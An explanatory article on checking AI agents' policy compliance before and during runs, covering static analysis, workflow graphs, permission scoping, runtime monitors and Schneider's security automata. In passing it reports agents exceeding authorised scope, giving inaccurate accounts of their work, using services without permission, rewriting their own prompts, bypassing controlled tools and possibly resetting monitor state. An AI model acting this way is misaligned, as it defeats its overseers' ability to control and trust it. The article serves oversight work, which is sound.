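# Static code compliance and runtime compliance for AI agents

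## Two questions about an agent and a policy

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides which tool to call next, with what arguments, and what to write to the people it deals with. Organisations that deploy agents have policies for them, with rules that come from law, contracts or the organisation itself. *Static code compliance* concerns whether the agent satisfies a policy when its code, prompts and list of tools are inspected without running it. *Runtime compliance* concerns whether one particular run satisfied the policy, and the answer can differ from the static one.

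### A refund and a marketing email

In *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) describe a customer-service agent for a shop. They took a sample application from OpenAI's Swarm toolkit and added a policy based on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The agent can look up a customer, place an order, issue a refund, send a service notice and send a marketing email. It needs no consent for support work, but it may send marketing email only after the customer has consented to marketing.

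In the refund dialogue, a customer names an order, and the agent looks up the account and refunds the item. The run complies because no marketing takes place. The sign-up dialogue goes the same way until the customer adds, "I already consented to marketing yesterday, just sign me up using my email." The agent then sends a marketing email, which breaks the policy because the shop has no consent on record. Only the shop's own opt-in mechanism can create that record, so a remark in the chat does not count.

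The agent's code, prompt and model weights are identical in both dialogues, so a reviewer could not tell from inspecting them which dialogue had taken place. The reviewer also could not judge compliance from the email call alone, because the same call with the same arguments would have complied if the customer had first ticked the shop's opt-in box.

### Artifact, run, trace and product

The *artifact* is everything that defines the agent before it runs: code, prompts, model version, tool list, permissions and configuration. The shop's customer database and the ledger of consents are not part of it, because they belong to the environment in which the agent works. *Soteria* (2026), which presents a system for planning an agent's actions and enforcing rules on them, instead defines an agent as a model, a set of tools, the state of the environment, and the specifications of correct behaviour.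 That definition may suit a formal treatment, but it makes the agent a different one every time a customer places an order, and an inspector needs an object that stays the same.

A *run* is one execution of an agent on one task in one environment, so each of the two dialogues is a run. An *event* is one recorded step of a run, and a *trace* is the ordered sequence of events that represents it. Kahani and colleagues sort events into six kinds: user messages, assistant messages, tool calls, tool results, consents and requests for erasure. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for verifying the traces of tool-using agents, limits traces to tool calls, each with a name, arguments, a result and a position in the order. A click on an opt-in box would not appear in such a trace unless the agent used a tool to look it up. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, let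 whoever builds the system decide how detailed the steps should be, but warn that coarse steps make rules imprecise.

The *product* is what the agent leaves behind when it finishes. In the sign-up dialogue, this is a refund in the shop's accounts and an email in the customer's inbox. A *policy* is a stated rule that an artifact or a run can satisfy or break. The product is usually easier to get hold of than the run, but checking only the product can miss a violation. The marketing email may be polite, accurate and correctly addressed, yet the run breaks the policy because something required did not happen before the agent sent it.

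### Two meanings of "code"

Static code compliance concerns the code that makes up the agent. The word "code" is ambiguous for a coding agent, which consists partly of code and also writes code, typically a patch to somebody's software. A scanner that reads the patch for bugs or leaked passwords analyses code without running it, so "static check" is a fair name. But scanning the patch gives no information about the agent's own source, prompts or permissions.

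A patch can also pass every test even though the run that produced it broke the project's rules. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules in Open-Source Communities* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) collects the rules that open-source projects have written for AI contributors. Some projects ban AI contributions. Others require contributors to disclose AI help, run certain checks before submitting, or leave critical steps to a human. To check for such violations, Yang and colleagues judge the whole record of the run, including the commands, the agent's messages and the text that accompanies the submission.

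How much a patch shows about an agent's compliance depends on the rule. *ANCHOR* (2026), a study of the constraints that programmers place on coding agents, mentions an agent that was told to keep a bug fix local but also rewrote neighbouring modules. That violation is visible when the patch is compared with the instruction. The study also mentions instructions about order, such as reproducing a failure before fixing it. Two agents could submit identical patches even if only one had followed that order. *ContextCov* (2026) cites the VS Code editor's instructions for agents, which forbid a particular compile command. An agent that runs the command has broken the rule, however good its patch is.

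*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) takes the other approach and scores coding agents on whether their commits follow the instructions in a project's context file, which contains standing directions for agents. This evaluates the agent's output, which is the right test for instructions about how the finished code should look. But a commit is weak evidence of whether the agent followed instructions about how to work.

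### Rules about form and rules about behaviour

Some policies govern what an artifact contains, such as a rule that source code must contain no passwords or that an agent's record must name an owner. Kaptein and colleagues propose a rule of this type, under which an agent's registration must state its purpose, risk class and owner, and the organisation rejects an incomplete registration before the agent gets any task. Inspecting the artifact is enough to determine whether it complies with such a rule. The agent's behaviour doesn't change the result, so an agent with a complete registration still complies with the documentation rule if it emails half the customer base by mistake.

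The consent rule is about behaviour, and so is a rule against leaking confidential data. Kaptein and colleagues use the data rule to show why single steps can mislead. A database read is innocuous, but a database read followed by an external email may be a leak. Each run either satisfies or breaks a rule of this type. Sending an email and refraining from sending one are both things that happen in a run, not in an artifact on a disk, so applying the rule to the artifact requires a further definition of compliance.

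Some rules don't fit this division neatly. Kaptein and colleagues list a restriction on operating hours among the rules that depend only on the agent, which the organisation can therefore check before a task starts. The organisation can check the hours then, but the answer also depends on the current time, so an inspector who had only the artifact could not give it.

### All possible runs and this run

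The standard move is to define the artifact's compliance by way of its runs. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, a paper of 2000 on what security monitors can and cannot enforce, represents a program by the set of executions it could produce and a policy by a test on that set. For rules that each run satisfies or breaks on its own, Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, reduce the test to a single relation between sets. Write Runs(A) for the set of all runs that artifact A could produce, and P for the set of all runs that satisfy the policy. Then:

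- artifact A complies if and only if Runs(A) ⊆ P (every run that A could produce is in P);
- run r complies if and only if r ∈ P (this one run is in P).

The two questions are different mathematical problems. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) compares an established technique for each. Model checking examines all executions of a model of the system. Runtime verification examines an execution the real system has produced, which is often easier to compute and requires no model of the system.

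If the artifact complies, every one of its runs complies, so a single violating run refutes the claim that the artifact complies. The sign-up dialogue refutes that claim for the shop's agent, however many other dialogues comply. A clean run does not prove the claim. *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture slides by Leucker and Stolz, makes the same familiar point about software testing, which can reveal errors but cannot prove that there are none. The refund dialogue is especially weak evidence because marketing never came up in it, so it satisfied the consent rule trivially. A million refund dialogues would satisfy the rule just as trivially.

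A non-compliant agent can still have compliant runs. The refund dialogue remains compliant even though the agent that conducted it is not.

The same agent can take different paths on the same task because its language model's output is partly random. Runs(A) must include every path the agent could produce, however improbable. Read strictly, this standard is hard to meet. An agent that has the email tool and is restrained only by a sentence in its prompt will probably fail, since a prompt, as Kaptein and colleagues argue, makes bad paths less likely without removing them. An agent with no means of sending email passes, whatever its model outputs.

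Many organisations would settle for something in between, such as a violation in fewer than one dialogue in ten thousand. That is reasonable, but it is a different policy because it limits a rate across many runs, and no single run can satisfy or break it. Clarkson and Schneider make the same point about a limit on a system's average response time over all its executions, which a system can meet even if a few are very slow.

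### When the artifact's verdict carries over

Suppose that an inspector has shown, by a sound method, that every possible run of an artifact complies. (A method is sound if it never passes an artifact that could produce a violating run under the conditions the method covers.) A reviewer with an actual run to judge would like to rely on this result and skip the examination of the run. That is legitimate under three conditions:

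- the artifact that ran is the one the inspector checked;
- the environment of the run is one that the check covered;
- the policy that the reviewer has to apply is the one that the inspector applied.

In symbols, the inspector has shown that Runs(A, E) ⊆ P, where E is the set of environments the check covered. If run r came from A in one of those environments, then r ∈ P. This conclusion does not follow if the artifact or policy is different, or if the environment is outside E.

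The artifact includes more than source code, so revising a prompt or adding a tool creates a new artifact. Kaptein and colleagues suggest using a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the underlying file does. The organisation computes the hash of the agent's definition at registration and again at the start of each task, and it treats every revision as a new registration. The hash reveals changes only to what it covers. If the definition only names a model that another company hosts, the hash stays the same when that company changes the model.

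Leucker and Schallhart point out that a formal proof may require assumptions about the system's environment, and they recommend checking those assumptions at run time. Leucker, writing in *ERCIM News*, mentions that the real environment can differ from the expected one in its timing and memory behaviour. For the shop, the assumption might be that only the opt-in form can write to the consent ledger. If the marketing department then imports an old mailing list into the ledger, the agent will find consents that no customer gave, and a proof about the agent's code will not prevent this.

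Two policies are the same only if they share a reading of the rule as well as its wording. Kahani and colleagues describe their formal version of the GDPR principles as one reasonable interpretation, and a shop's lawyers might prefer another. The policies don't always have to match, however, because an agent that complies with a stricter policy also complies with a looser one. For example, an agent that never sends marketing email also satisfies the consent rule.

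An earlier verdict can go out of date in the middle of a task. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an insurance agent that is allowed to settle claims on its own if the payout is under $5,000. The agent approves a claim for $4,800, but before the money is sent, the loss estimate rises to $7,200, which requires a senior's approval. The agent's approval was valid when it was given, but paying the claim based on it would now be a mistake.

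A run can still comply with the policy if one of the three conditions fails, but the reviewer can no longer infer compliance from the artifact's check and must examine the run itself. If an artifact passed its check and one of its runs violated the policy, either the check was unsound or at least one of the conditions failed, so an investigator has only those possibilities to examine.

### Judging, enforcing and finishing the task

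A *monitor* is a program that reads events as they occur and reports whether the run has broken a policy. Leucker and Schallhart restrict the term "runtime verification" to this kind of detection, which typically does not change the program's execution. *Enforcement* means stopping or changing an action to prevent a violation. The mechanisms that Schneider analyses terminate a program that is about to break a policy. The tool that Kahani and colleagues built can allow an action, remove data from it or block it. The field has not agreed on what its basic terms mean, according to the textbook chapter *Introduction to Runtime Verification*.

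Enforcement matters to the definitions because it changes which run takes place. If a blocker sits between the shop's agent and its email tool, the sign-up dialogue ends without an email. Whether the attempt still counts as a violation depends on how one reads the policy. If the blocker is part of the agent's configuration, it is also part of the artifact, so adding it may make a non-compliant agent compliant. An organisation may be able to judge runs it cannot change. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of third-party agent services that supply logs but no way to intercept an action.

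Task success is a separate question from compliance. *Soteria* calls a run *useful* if the environment ends up in the state the task called for, and *conformant* if its trace satisfies every specification and each tool call meets its preconditions. The sign-up dialogue was useful, since the customer got everything they asked for, but it was not conformant.

An agent can also comply with a policy and still be useless. Kaptein and colleagues note that an organisation could reduce its violations to zero by blocking every task, but then no work would get done. Failing at a task does not count as compliance either. In projects that ban AI contributions, Yang and colleagues count an agent as compliant only if it declines the work and cites the ban as its reason. If an agent submits nothing because it could not fix the bug, they record neither compliance nor a violation.

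## What can be established before the agent runs

Before an agent runs, an inspector has only the artifact and must work out from it what every possible run could do. Software engineers have long had this problem with ordinary programs, and their methods apply to agents too, with the same limits.

### False alarms and missed violations

*Static analysis* examines a program's code without executing it. One common technique, taint analysis, follows untrusted data through the code. The analyst lists the places where untrusted data enters and the places where it could do damage, such as a function that executes whatever text it receives. The tool then searches for a path from one to the other with no cleaning step in between. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a scanner of this type for agents written in Python. The scanner treats the language model's replies as untrusted and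 also searches configuration files for exposed passwords and excessive permissions.

A scanner can raise a false alarm by reporting a problem that no run could produce, or miss a violation by passing code that could produce one. Zhang and colleagues tested their scanner on 22 samples containing 42 known flaws. It found 40 and raised six false alarms. Semgrep, a general-purpose scanner, raised no false alarms but found only 10. The team assembled the benchmark itself, so the results may favor its own tool.

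The scanner follows data only within a single function. If one function receives a customer's text and passes it to another that executes it, the scanner can miss the connection. It can also raise a false alarm about a function when another function has already cleaned its input.

Gathering more evidence about a tool can reduce missed threats but increase false alarms. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) vetted 16 agent tools, half of them malicious variants with harmless-looking descriptions. It classified 88% correctly using the tools' descriptions, their calls to the operating system and the effects of mock runs. Adding source-code analysis uncovered more risky behaviour but also blocked more harmless tools that had broad powers.

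A sound analysis avoids missing violations by considering a set of runs R that includes every real run, so Runs(A) ⊆ R. If R ⊆ P, every real run complies. If R contains a violating run, either the program can produce that run or the analysis was too cautious and included an impossible one.

### What 617 findings show

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Agent Audit produced 617 security findings in a scan of six prominent open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. The tool classed 269 of the findings as critical and put 134 in its highest confidence tier. Three of the researchers also wrote the Agent Audit paper.

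About 64% of the findings concern tool functions that accept unvalidated input from the language model. A function that passes the model's text to a command line, for example, does harm only if the model writes a harmful command, the program reaches the function, and nothing stops the command afterwards. A sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine, might stop it. The scanner finds a pattern in the code but does not show that all these conditions will be met in a run. Nian and colleagues make the same point about their own example, in which a scan finds missing logs and approval steps without proving that a violation will occur.

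The word "critical" describes how bad the consequences could be, not how likely they are. Some projects also contain the pattern by design. CodeAct, for example, lets a model act by writing Python code, which the system then executes. One organisation's policy may allow this and another's may forbid it, but Agent Audit looks for general security weaknesses, not violations of a particular organisation's rules. Its findings are still useful as a list of places to inspect.

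### Rice's theorem

Better engineering can reduce false alarms and missed violations, but no checker can avoid both for every program. Suppose there were a perfect checker for the policy "never send email", one that always finished and answered correctly for any program.

For any program Q, we can write a new program that runs Q in a simulator with no outside connection and then sends one email. The new program sends an email if and only if Q eventually finishes. The perfect checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

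Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that if some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. "Behaviour" here means what the program outputs for each input, including any emails it sends. The theorem does not cover rules about form, such as whether a registration names an owner.

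Every checker for a behaviour policy must therefore sometimes raise a false alarm, miss a violation or fail to answer. Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle try every state of the machine, but there are far too many states for this to be practical. The theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs. For example, even an imperfect checker can prove that a program will not send email if the program contains no instruction for communicating with anything.

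### What a language model adds

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the condition for sending an email, and an analyst can read it in the code. An agent's code usually contains a loop instead, which sends the conversation to the language model, reads a tool's name and arguments from the reply, runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and repeats. An analyst who sees only this loop can tell only that the agent might call any of its tools, in any order.

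The agent's choice of tool depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, and on text that arrives during the run. The weights behind the shop's agent contain no readable rule about when to believe a customer who claims to have consented, and the customer had not yet written the message when the inspector examined the agent.

The main obstacle to analysing a single reply is the number of possible inputs. A message of 1,000 tokens (word fragments), drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10^5,000 forms. Rice's theorem is less of an obstacle here, because a model produces a reply of limited length in a limited number of steps.

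Existing analysis tools need a different list of untrusted inputs for agents. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the software that runs agents on users' machines, notes that taint analysis for web applications typically starts from data in web requests. For agents, it would also have to start from users' goals, retrieved documents, tool outputs and the arguments the model writes.

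An inspector does not need to predict what the model will do if they assume the worst case, in which it may request any available tool with any arguments at any time. The set R then contains every run that the surrounding code permits. If no run in R violates a policy, the agent complies with that policy whatever the model, prompt or customer. The shop's agent fails this test because only the model's judgement prevents a customer's remark from leading to a marketing email.

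### Removing a capability

An agent with no email tool and no other way to send email cannot send email in any run. The model may still generate an instruction to send one, or even a false report that one was sent, but no code exists to carry out the instruction. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) applies this reasoning to credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to services. An agent cannot misuse a credential it doesn't have, however well it reasons or evades oversight.

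It is difficult to show that the agent has no other route. The shop's agent can also send service notices, so if it writes their text, it could put an advertisement in one. Kaptein and colleagues mention an agent that writes its own helper function to send email, bypassing the tool the organisation controls. An agent might also ask another agent to send the message. An inspector cannot rely on the names of the tools either. The malicious tools in Ravindran and Deochake's experiment kept the original descriptions and outward functions of the harmless tools they imitated.

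Proving that no route exists is often easier at a level below the agent's code. If the agent's machine can connect only to the order database, the inspector needs to check that the database cannot pass messages on, but doesn't have to predict what code the agent might write.

Removing a capability also removes its legitimate uses. For example, a shop that blocks all marketing email can't send it to customers who asked for it. Using tasks from an invented company, Noyan tested a compromise that gives each task only the permissions it seems to need. Each department has a fixed limit on its permissions, and a small language model predicts from the task description which of 15 permissions the task requires.

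Compared with granting everything, the department ceilings alone removed 27.9% of the exposed permissions, weighted by risk. Adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. But the classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks.

The agent cannot use a permission that has been withheld for its task, but the classifier only predicts which permissions to withhold. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant too many permissions if an attacker has tampered with the task description.

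### Fixing the order

An agent can keep its email tool and still be provably unable to skip approval if ordinary code controls when the tool runs. Frameworks such as LangGraph let developers define an agent as a *workflow graph*, in which nodes are steps, such as a model call, a tool call or a human review, and edges are the permitted moves between them. The model may write the text and choose between branches, but it can only move along these edges.

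Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, describe a program that extracts these graphs from four agent frameworks and checks them. To determine whether a human always reviews an email before the agent sends it, the program:

1. deletes every human-review node from the graph;
2. finds all the nodes that it can still reach from the start;
3. reports a path without review if the email tool is among them.

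If the email tool can't be reached once the review steps are removed from the agent's graph, then every path to it in the full graph passes through a review. One program ran its structural checks on a graph of 5,000 nodes in about a tenth of a second.

For more complicated ordering rules, Xavier and colleagues convert each rule into an automaton, a simple machine whose state records which relevant steps have already happened. Their program then explores every reachable combination of a graph node and an automaton state. With V nodes and Q states, there are at most V × Q combinations, so the search is finite even if loops in the graph allow infinitely many paths.

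The team wrote 18 workflows and used them to compare this search with random traces. For two common rule types, the search found every violation that the traces had revealed. It also found a workflow that lacked a human review after the agent drafted an email. The random traces had not revealed this violation because none of them took that path.

These proofs are reliable only if the graph is accurate. For LangGraph, the program identifies human-review steps by looking for "human" in their names, so it mistakes a review step for a model call if the name lacks that word. A model call with "human" in its name could presumably pass as a review. Some frameworks let an agent change its workflow during a run, and then someone has to check the new graph. The program assumes every branch is possible, so it can raise false alarms about paths that no run would take. Xavier and colleagues have not measured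 how often this happens.

To guarantee human approval, the code must include a review step on every path, refuse to send after a rejection, and send the text that the reviewer saw, not a later draft. In *From Craft to Constitution*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) object that several major frameworks rely on the developer to put approval steps in the right places. Checking the graph partly addresses this problem because it can find a misplaced step before anyone uses the agent.

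The shop could enforce the order of steps with a single function. Before sending a marketing email, the function checks the consent ledger for the customer and stops if there is no entry. If all marketing email has to go through this function, no run can send any to a customer without a recorded consent, even if the model is still easily misled.

### Eight policies and when to check them

Kaptein and colleagues give eight example policies and sort them by whether an organisation can check them before a task starts. Their paper is conceptual and presents no experimental results. Two of its three authors list an affiliation with Kyvvu, which is developing a system for checking agents' actions at runtime, so the company has a commercial interest in the paper's conclusion that such systems are necessary.

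The last column below adds a way of securing each policy in advance, using the methods already described.

| Policy | What breaks it | Pre-task check, according to Kaptein and colleagues | What could secure it in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent integrity | The agent's definition differs from the registered one | Yes | A definition that the agent cannot change while running |
| Documentation | The registration lacks a purpose, risk class or owner | Yes | Inspection of the registration |
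| Personal data | The agent accesses personal data without an earlier classification step | No | A fixed order, or no access to personal data |
| Approval | A high-risk agent takes an external action without earlier human approval | No | A fixed order, or no external actions |
| Data exfiltration | The agent sends data outside after reading sensitive data | No | No access to sensitive data, or no route for sending |
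| Information barrier | The agent accesses one side of a barrier and then deals with the other | No | Access to one side only, including through other agents |
| Execution bounds | The run takes too many steps | No | A step limit in the agent's loop |
| Operating hours | The agent operates outside permitted hours | Yes | A forced stop at closing time |

Two of these policies produce a graded score. For data exfiltration, the score is the highest sensitivity level the agent has accessed, divided by the maximum level. If an agent has read data at level 3 out of 5 and tries to send something outside, the score is 0.6. The score for execution bounds rises with each step until it reaches 1 at the limit.

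Some policies that depend on earlier steps can be enforced before the agent runs. For example, an agent cannot break the approval policy if its workflow puts approval on every path to an external action. Access restrictions alone are enough if they leave the agent without any external actions. Kaptein and colleagues claim that policies that depend on earlier steps "can only be enforced at runtime" and that no access restriction can enforce them, which is too strong if taken literally.

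The shop's function checks the ledger while the agent is running, as would a monitor built into the program, so a defender of the claim could reply that fixed code also operates at runtime. Even so, the inspector can know before the first task that no run will break the rule, without a separate system that evaluates every step. If "enforced at runtime" includes this case, it also includes a simple ban on email, which takes effect when the agent tries to send something. The claim would then no longer distinguish policies that depend on earlier steps from other policies about behaviour.

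The claim is more convincing for agents that need to keep their freedom. Ravindran and Deochake point out that network access may be appropriate for a weather query but unsafe after the agent has read sensitive local data. An organisation could rule out the unsafe sequence by never granting an agent both permissions, but this stricter policy would also block harmless work.

Noyan's experiment included rules against granting certain combinations of permissions to the same task. With the classifier switched off, these rules reduced the permission ceilings of three departments by 11.5–13.6%, but they also blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Noyan concludes that such rules should apply during the run, with more finely divided permissions.

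A narrower version of the claim therefore seems right. Suppose an agent needs both database access and an email tool, can use them in any order, and is allowed to send email after harmless reads but not after sensitive ones. The artifact then permits both compliant and noncompliant sequences, so something has to check the agent's earlier actions during the run. Many useful agents probably fit this description.

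The "yes" for operating hours is also questionable, because a run can continue after the permitted hours end. Suppose an agent may operate from 9:00 to 17:00. It starts a task at 16:50, passes the check, and is still emailing customers at 17:20. If the policy limits only when tasks may start, the check at the start is enough. If it limits when the agent may act, the organisation has to repeat the check or stop every run at 17:00.

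The integrity policy has the same gap. It compares hashes only when a task starts, and Kaptein and colleagues note that agents that can execute code can modify their own prompts while running. Such an agent could pass the check and then finish the task under unregistered instructions.

### Test runs as a sample

When no proof is available, organisations usually test the agent on sample tasks. Test runs without violations cannot prove that the artifact complies, but they can support a claim about how often violations occur.

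Suppose that each run has the same probability p of breaking the policy, independently of the others. The probability of seeing no violations in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. For 300 clean runs:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

After n runs without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 3/n. For 300 clean runs, that is about 1%, or 100 violating runs in 10,000. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but 300 clean runs cannot rule out a rate just under 1%, which a shop with thousands of customers would soon notice. To support a claim of fewer than one violation in 10,000 runs, the shop would need about 30,000 clean runs.

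The calculation also assumes that deployment resembles the test. Suppose marketing came up in only 30 of the shop's 300 test dialogues. The bound for dialogues about marketing is then nearly 10%, because the other 270 hardly tested the consent rule. If a promotion later brings in many customers asking about special offers, the overall rate could be well above 1%. Customers who discover that a false claim of consent works may also repeat it, and that behavior can't be predicted from a random sample of polite test dialogues.

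Repeating one dialogue 300 times doesn't solve the problem, because the result applies only to that dialogue, even though the model's random choices may differ each time.

### A release decision based on test runs

AI companies use this kind of evidence when they decide whether to release a model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model of that name, reported a test of whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases when it ran without production safeguards, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

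That is a large improvement, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many cases were tested. Finding no violations in 50 independent cases would put an upper bound of about 6% on the violation rate, compared with about 0.3% for 1,000 cases. OpenAI designed the test in response to its agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the test provides good evidence about a known type of failure but weaker evidence about other types.

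Later that month, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it tended to exceed a task's authorised scope without checking back. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, it also used external tools and services without asking permission.

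Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and telling users what work it had done. She also described a trade-off in safety and alignment. This suggests that OpenAI was judging how often and how seriously the model misbehaved, not whether it could ever misbehave. Test runs are the right kind of evidence for judging frequency and severity if they resemble what users will ask for.

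The decision was about a model, which is only one part of an agent. An organisation could have prevented GPT-6.1 Astra from using external services by giving it no way to reach them, but that approach would not have prevented false reports, because an agent that can write to its user can write something untrue.

According to Engadget, OpenAI planned to keep the same base model for later versions, investigate the cause of the problems, and use further training to reward correct behaviour. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November 2026. Because this is a different version, neither the clean result for GPT-6 Astra nor the poor results for GPT-6.1 Astra are enough to establish how it behaves. OpenAI rated its cybersecurity risk "critical", extended its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous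 requests.

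## Which policies a single run can settle

Test runs support claims about how often an agent misbehaves. A reviewer with one actual run only has to decide whether that run's trace satisfies the policy. This is simplest for *trace properties*, which are policies that each run satisfies or breaks on its own. Even then, the reviewer may be unable to decide while the run is still going.

### Safety and liveness

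Suppose that customers can ask the shop to erase their data, and that the shop has two rules about this:

- **Disclosure rule:** after the shop erases a customer's data, the agent never discloses it (it might still find the data in an old conversation, for example).
- **Erasure rule:** the shop eventually honours every erasure request.

Here are the beginnings of two traces:

- Trace 1: erase Ana's data → refund Ben → disclose Ana's address
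- Trace 2: Ana requests erasure → refund Ben → refund Carl

Trace 1 breaks the disclosure rule at its third event. Nothing the agent does later can change that, because the disclosure stays in the trace. In trace 2, the shop has not honoured Ana's request, but it hasn't broken the erasure rule either, because the erasure could still come later, even after a thousand more refunds.

The disclosure rule is a *safety property*, which means that every violation happens by a specific point in the trace, and nothing afterward can repair it. Let P again be the set of traces that satisfy the policy, and let t[..i] be the first i events of trace t. Then P is a safety property if, for every trace t outside P, there is some i such that every trace beginning with t[..i] is also outside P.

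The erasure rule is a *liveness property*, meaning that every finite trace has at least one continuation that satisfies it, so no finite trace can show that the shop violated it. Clarkson and Schneider cite a proof that every trace property combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, a rule might require the shop to stop using Ana's data as soon as she asks and to delete it eventually. A finite trace can show a violation of the first requirement but not the second.

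The wording of a rule can hide this difference. Schneider describes a policy under which, once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except provide the service. This is a safety property, and a seller who takes the money and shuts down satisfies it. Customers would presumably prefer a rule that payment guarantees service, but that is not a safety property.

The erasure rule applies to the shop, so the end of the agent's run doesn't settle whether the rule was followed. A nightly job might erase Ana's data hours after the agent has finished talking to her. If the policy instead requires the agent to erase the data before the run ends, a complete trace without an erasure violates it.

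### Adding a deadline

If the shop has to erase Ana's data within 30 days of her request, a trace that reaches day 31 without an erasure has permanently broken the rule. The deadline therefore makes the erasure rule a safety property. Schneider describes the same change in rules about access to computer resources. A finite trace can't show that someone will wait forever, but it can show that someone has waited longer than a fixed number of seconds.

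Checking the deadline, however, requires a trace that records the passing of time as well as events. If the agent handles no customers between day 20 and day 40, no event marks the moment when the shop missed the deadline. The trace also has to extend beyond one conversation and follow Ana's request through the shop's systems, because a five-minute dialogue in which she asks for erasure can't show what happened a month later.

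### Three verdicts

A monitor judges a trace that is still growing. Runtime verification therefore commonly uses three verdicts:

- *violated*, if no continuation of the trace can satisfy the policy;
- *satisfied*, if every continuation satisfies it;
- *not yet known*, if some continuations satisfy it and others break it.

Which verdicts a monitor can ever reach depends on the policy:

| Policy | Can the verdict become "violated"? | Can it become "satisfied"? |
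|---|---|---|
| The agent never discloses data after its erasure | Yes, at the disclosure | Not while the agent can still disclose data |
| The agent eventually sends a receipt | No | Yes, when it sends one |
| The shop eventually honours every erasure request | No | No, because another customer may ask |
| The shop honours every erasure request within 30 days | Yes, when it misses a deadline | No, because another customer may ask |

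A monitor for the erasure rule without a deadline would report "not yet known" forever, whatever the shop did. It could list the open requests but never raise an alarm.

For a safety property, the verdict is usually "not yet known" while a run continues without a violation. If the run ends without one, the reviewer can conclude that it complied, since no further events can follow. Waiting doesn't fix a gap in the log, because later events won't reveal what went unrecorded.

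### An automaton for confidential data

Schneider represents safety properties as *security automata*. Like the automata that Xavier and colleagues build from ordering rules, they use a state to keep track of earlier events. A security automaton rejects the trace if its current state has no move for the next event. This one, adapted from Schneider's example, represents the rule "no external send after reading confidential data":

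```
                 read confidential data
start --> CLEAN ------------------------> EXPOSED
          stays here on any               stays here on any event
          other event                     except an external send
```

Suppose the agent emails a supplier, reads a confidential contract, writes a summary and emails the supplier again. The automaton is still in CLEAN after the first email. It moves to EXPOSED when the agent reads the contract and stays there while the agent writes the summary. EXPOSED has no move for an external send, so the automaton rejects the trace at the second email, even if the two emails are identical.

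Two states are enough because the automaton doesn't need to store which document the agent read, or when. The disclosure rule needs more memory, since the automaton has to keep a list of every customer whose data the shop has erased. Schneider's definition allows infinitely many states, but he expects real policies to need only modest storage.

The automaton works only if its definition of an external send covers every route by which data can leave, and Schneider warns that some routes may be obscure. For example, an agent might send part of the contract to an outside company by typing it into a web search.

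### What a monitor can enforce by halting a run

To enforce this rule, a monitor can run the automaton alongside the agent and stop the agent just before any event that the automaton would reject. Schneider asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it sees only the steps of the current run and can only halt it. He showed that every such policy is a safety property:

1. The monitor has no information about other runs, so the policy must be one that each run satisfies or breaks on its own.
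2. The monitor can't see the future. If the trace so far breaks the policy, the monitor must halt the run, even if a later event would have put things right, because the run might end before that event. The policy therefore can't allow later events to redeem a bad beginning.
3. The monitor has to reject a bad run after a finite number of events, so every violation must show within a finite number of events.

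If the erasure rule has no deadline, the second step leads to an absurd result. As soon as Ana asks for erasure, the trace contains an unhonoured request, so the monitor would have to halt the run before the shop could honour it.

A monitor for an agent may refuse a tool call and return an error message, so that the model can try something else. Schneider considers monitors that can notify a program of an attempted violation as well as halt the program, and concludes that the ability to notify doesn't let them enforce any additional policies.

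A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. The limit on waiting time is a safety property, but time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, halting works, because a halted program takes no more steps. Schneider also assumes that the program cannot tamper with the monitor. An agent that can run code on the machine where the automaton stores its state might reset that state to CLEAN.

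### Rewriting the program instead

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitoring with static analysis and with *program rewriting*, which changes a program before it runs so that the new version can't break the policy.

In this model, static analysis has to accept or reject every program correctly within a finite time. It can enforce a rule that a program must finish within 100 steps, because the program can read at most 100 symbols of input in that time and the analyst can try every combination. It can't enforce a rule that a program must never write to a disk's boot sector, which the computer reads when it starts. No algorithm can decide this for all programs, for much the same reason as in Rice's theorem. A monitor can enforce this rule because it can wait until the program is about to write there and then intervene.

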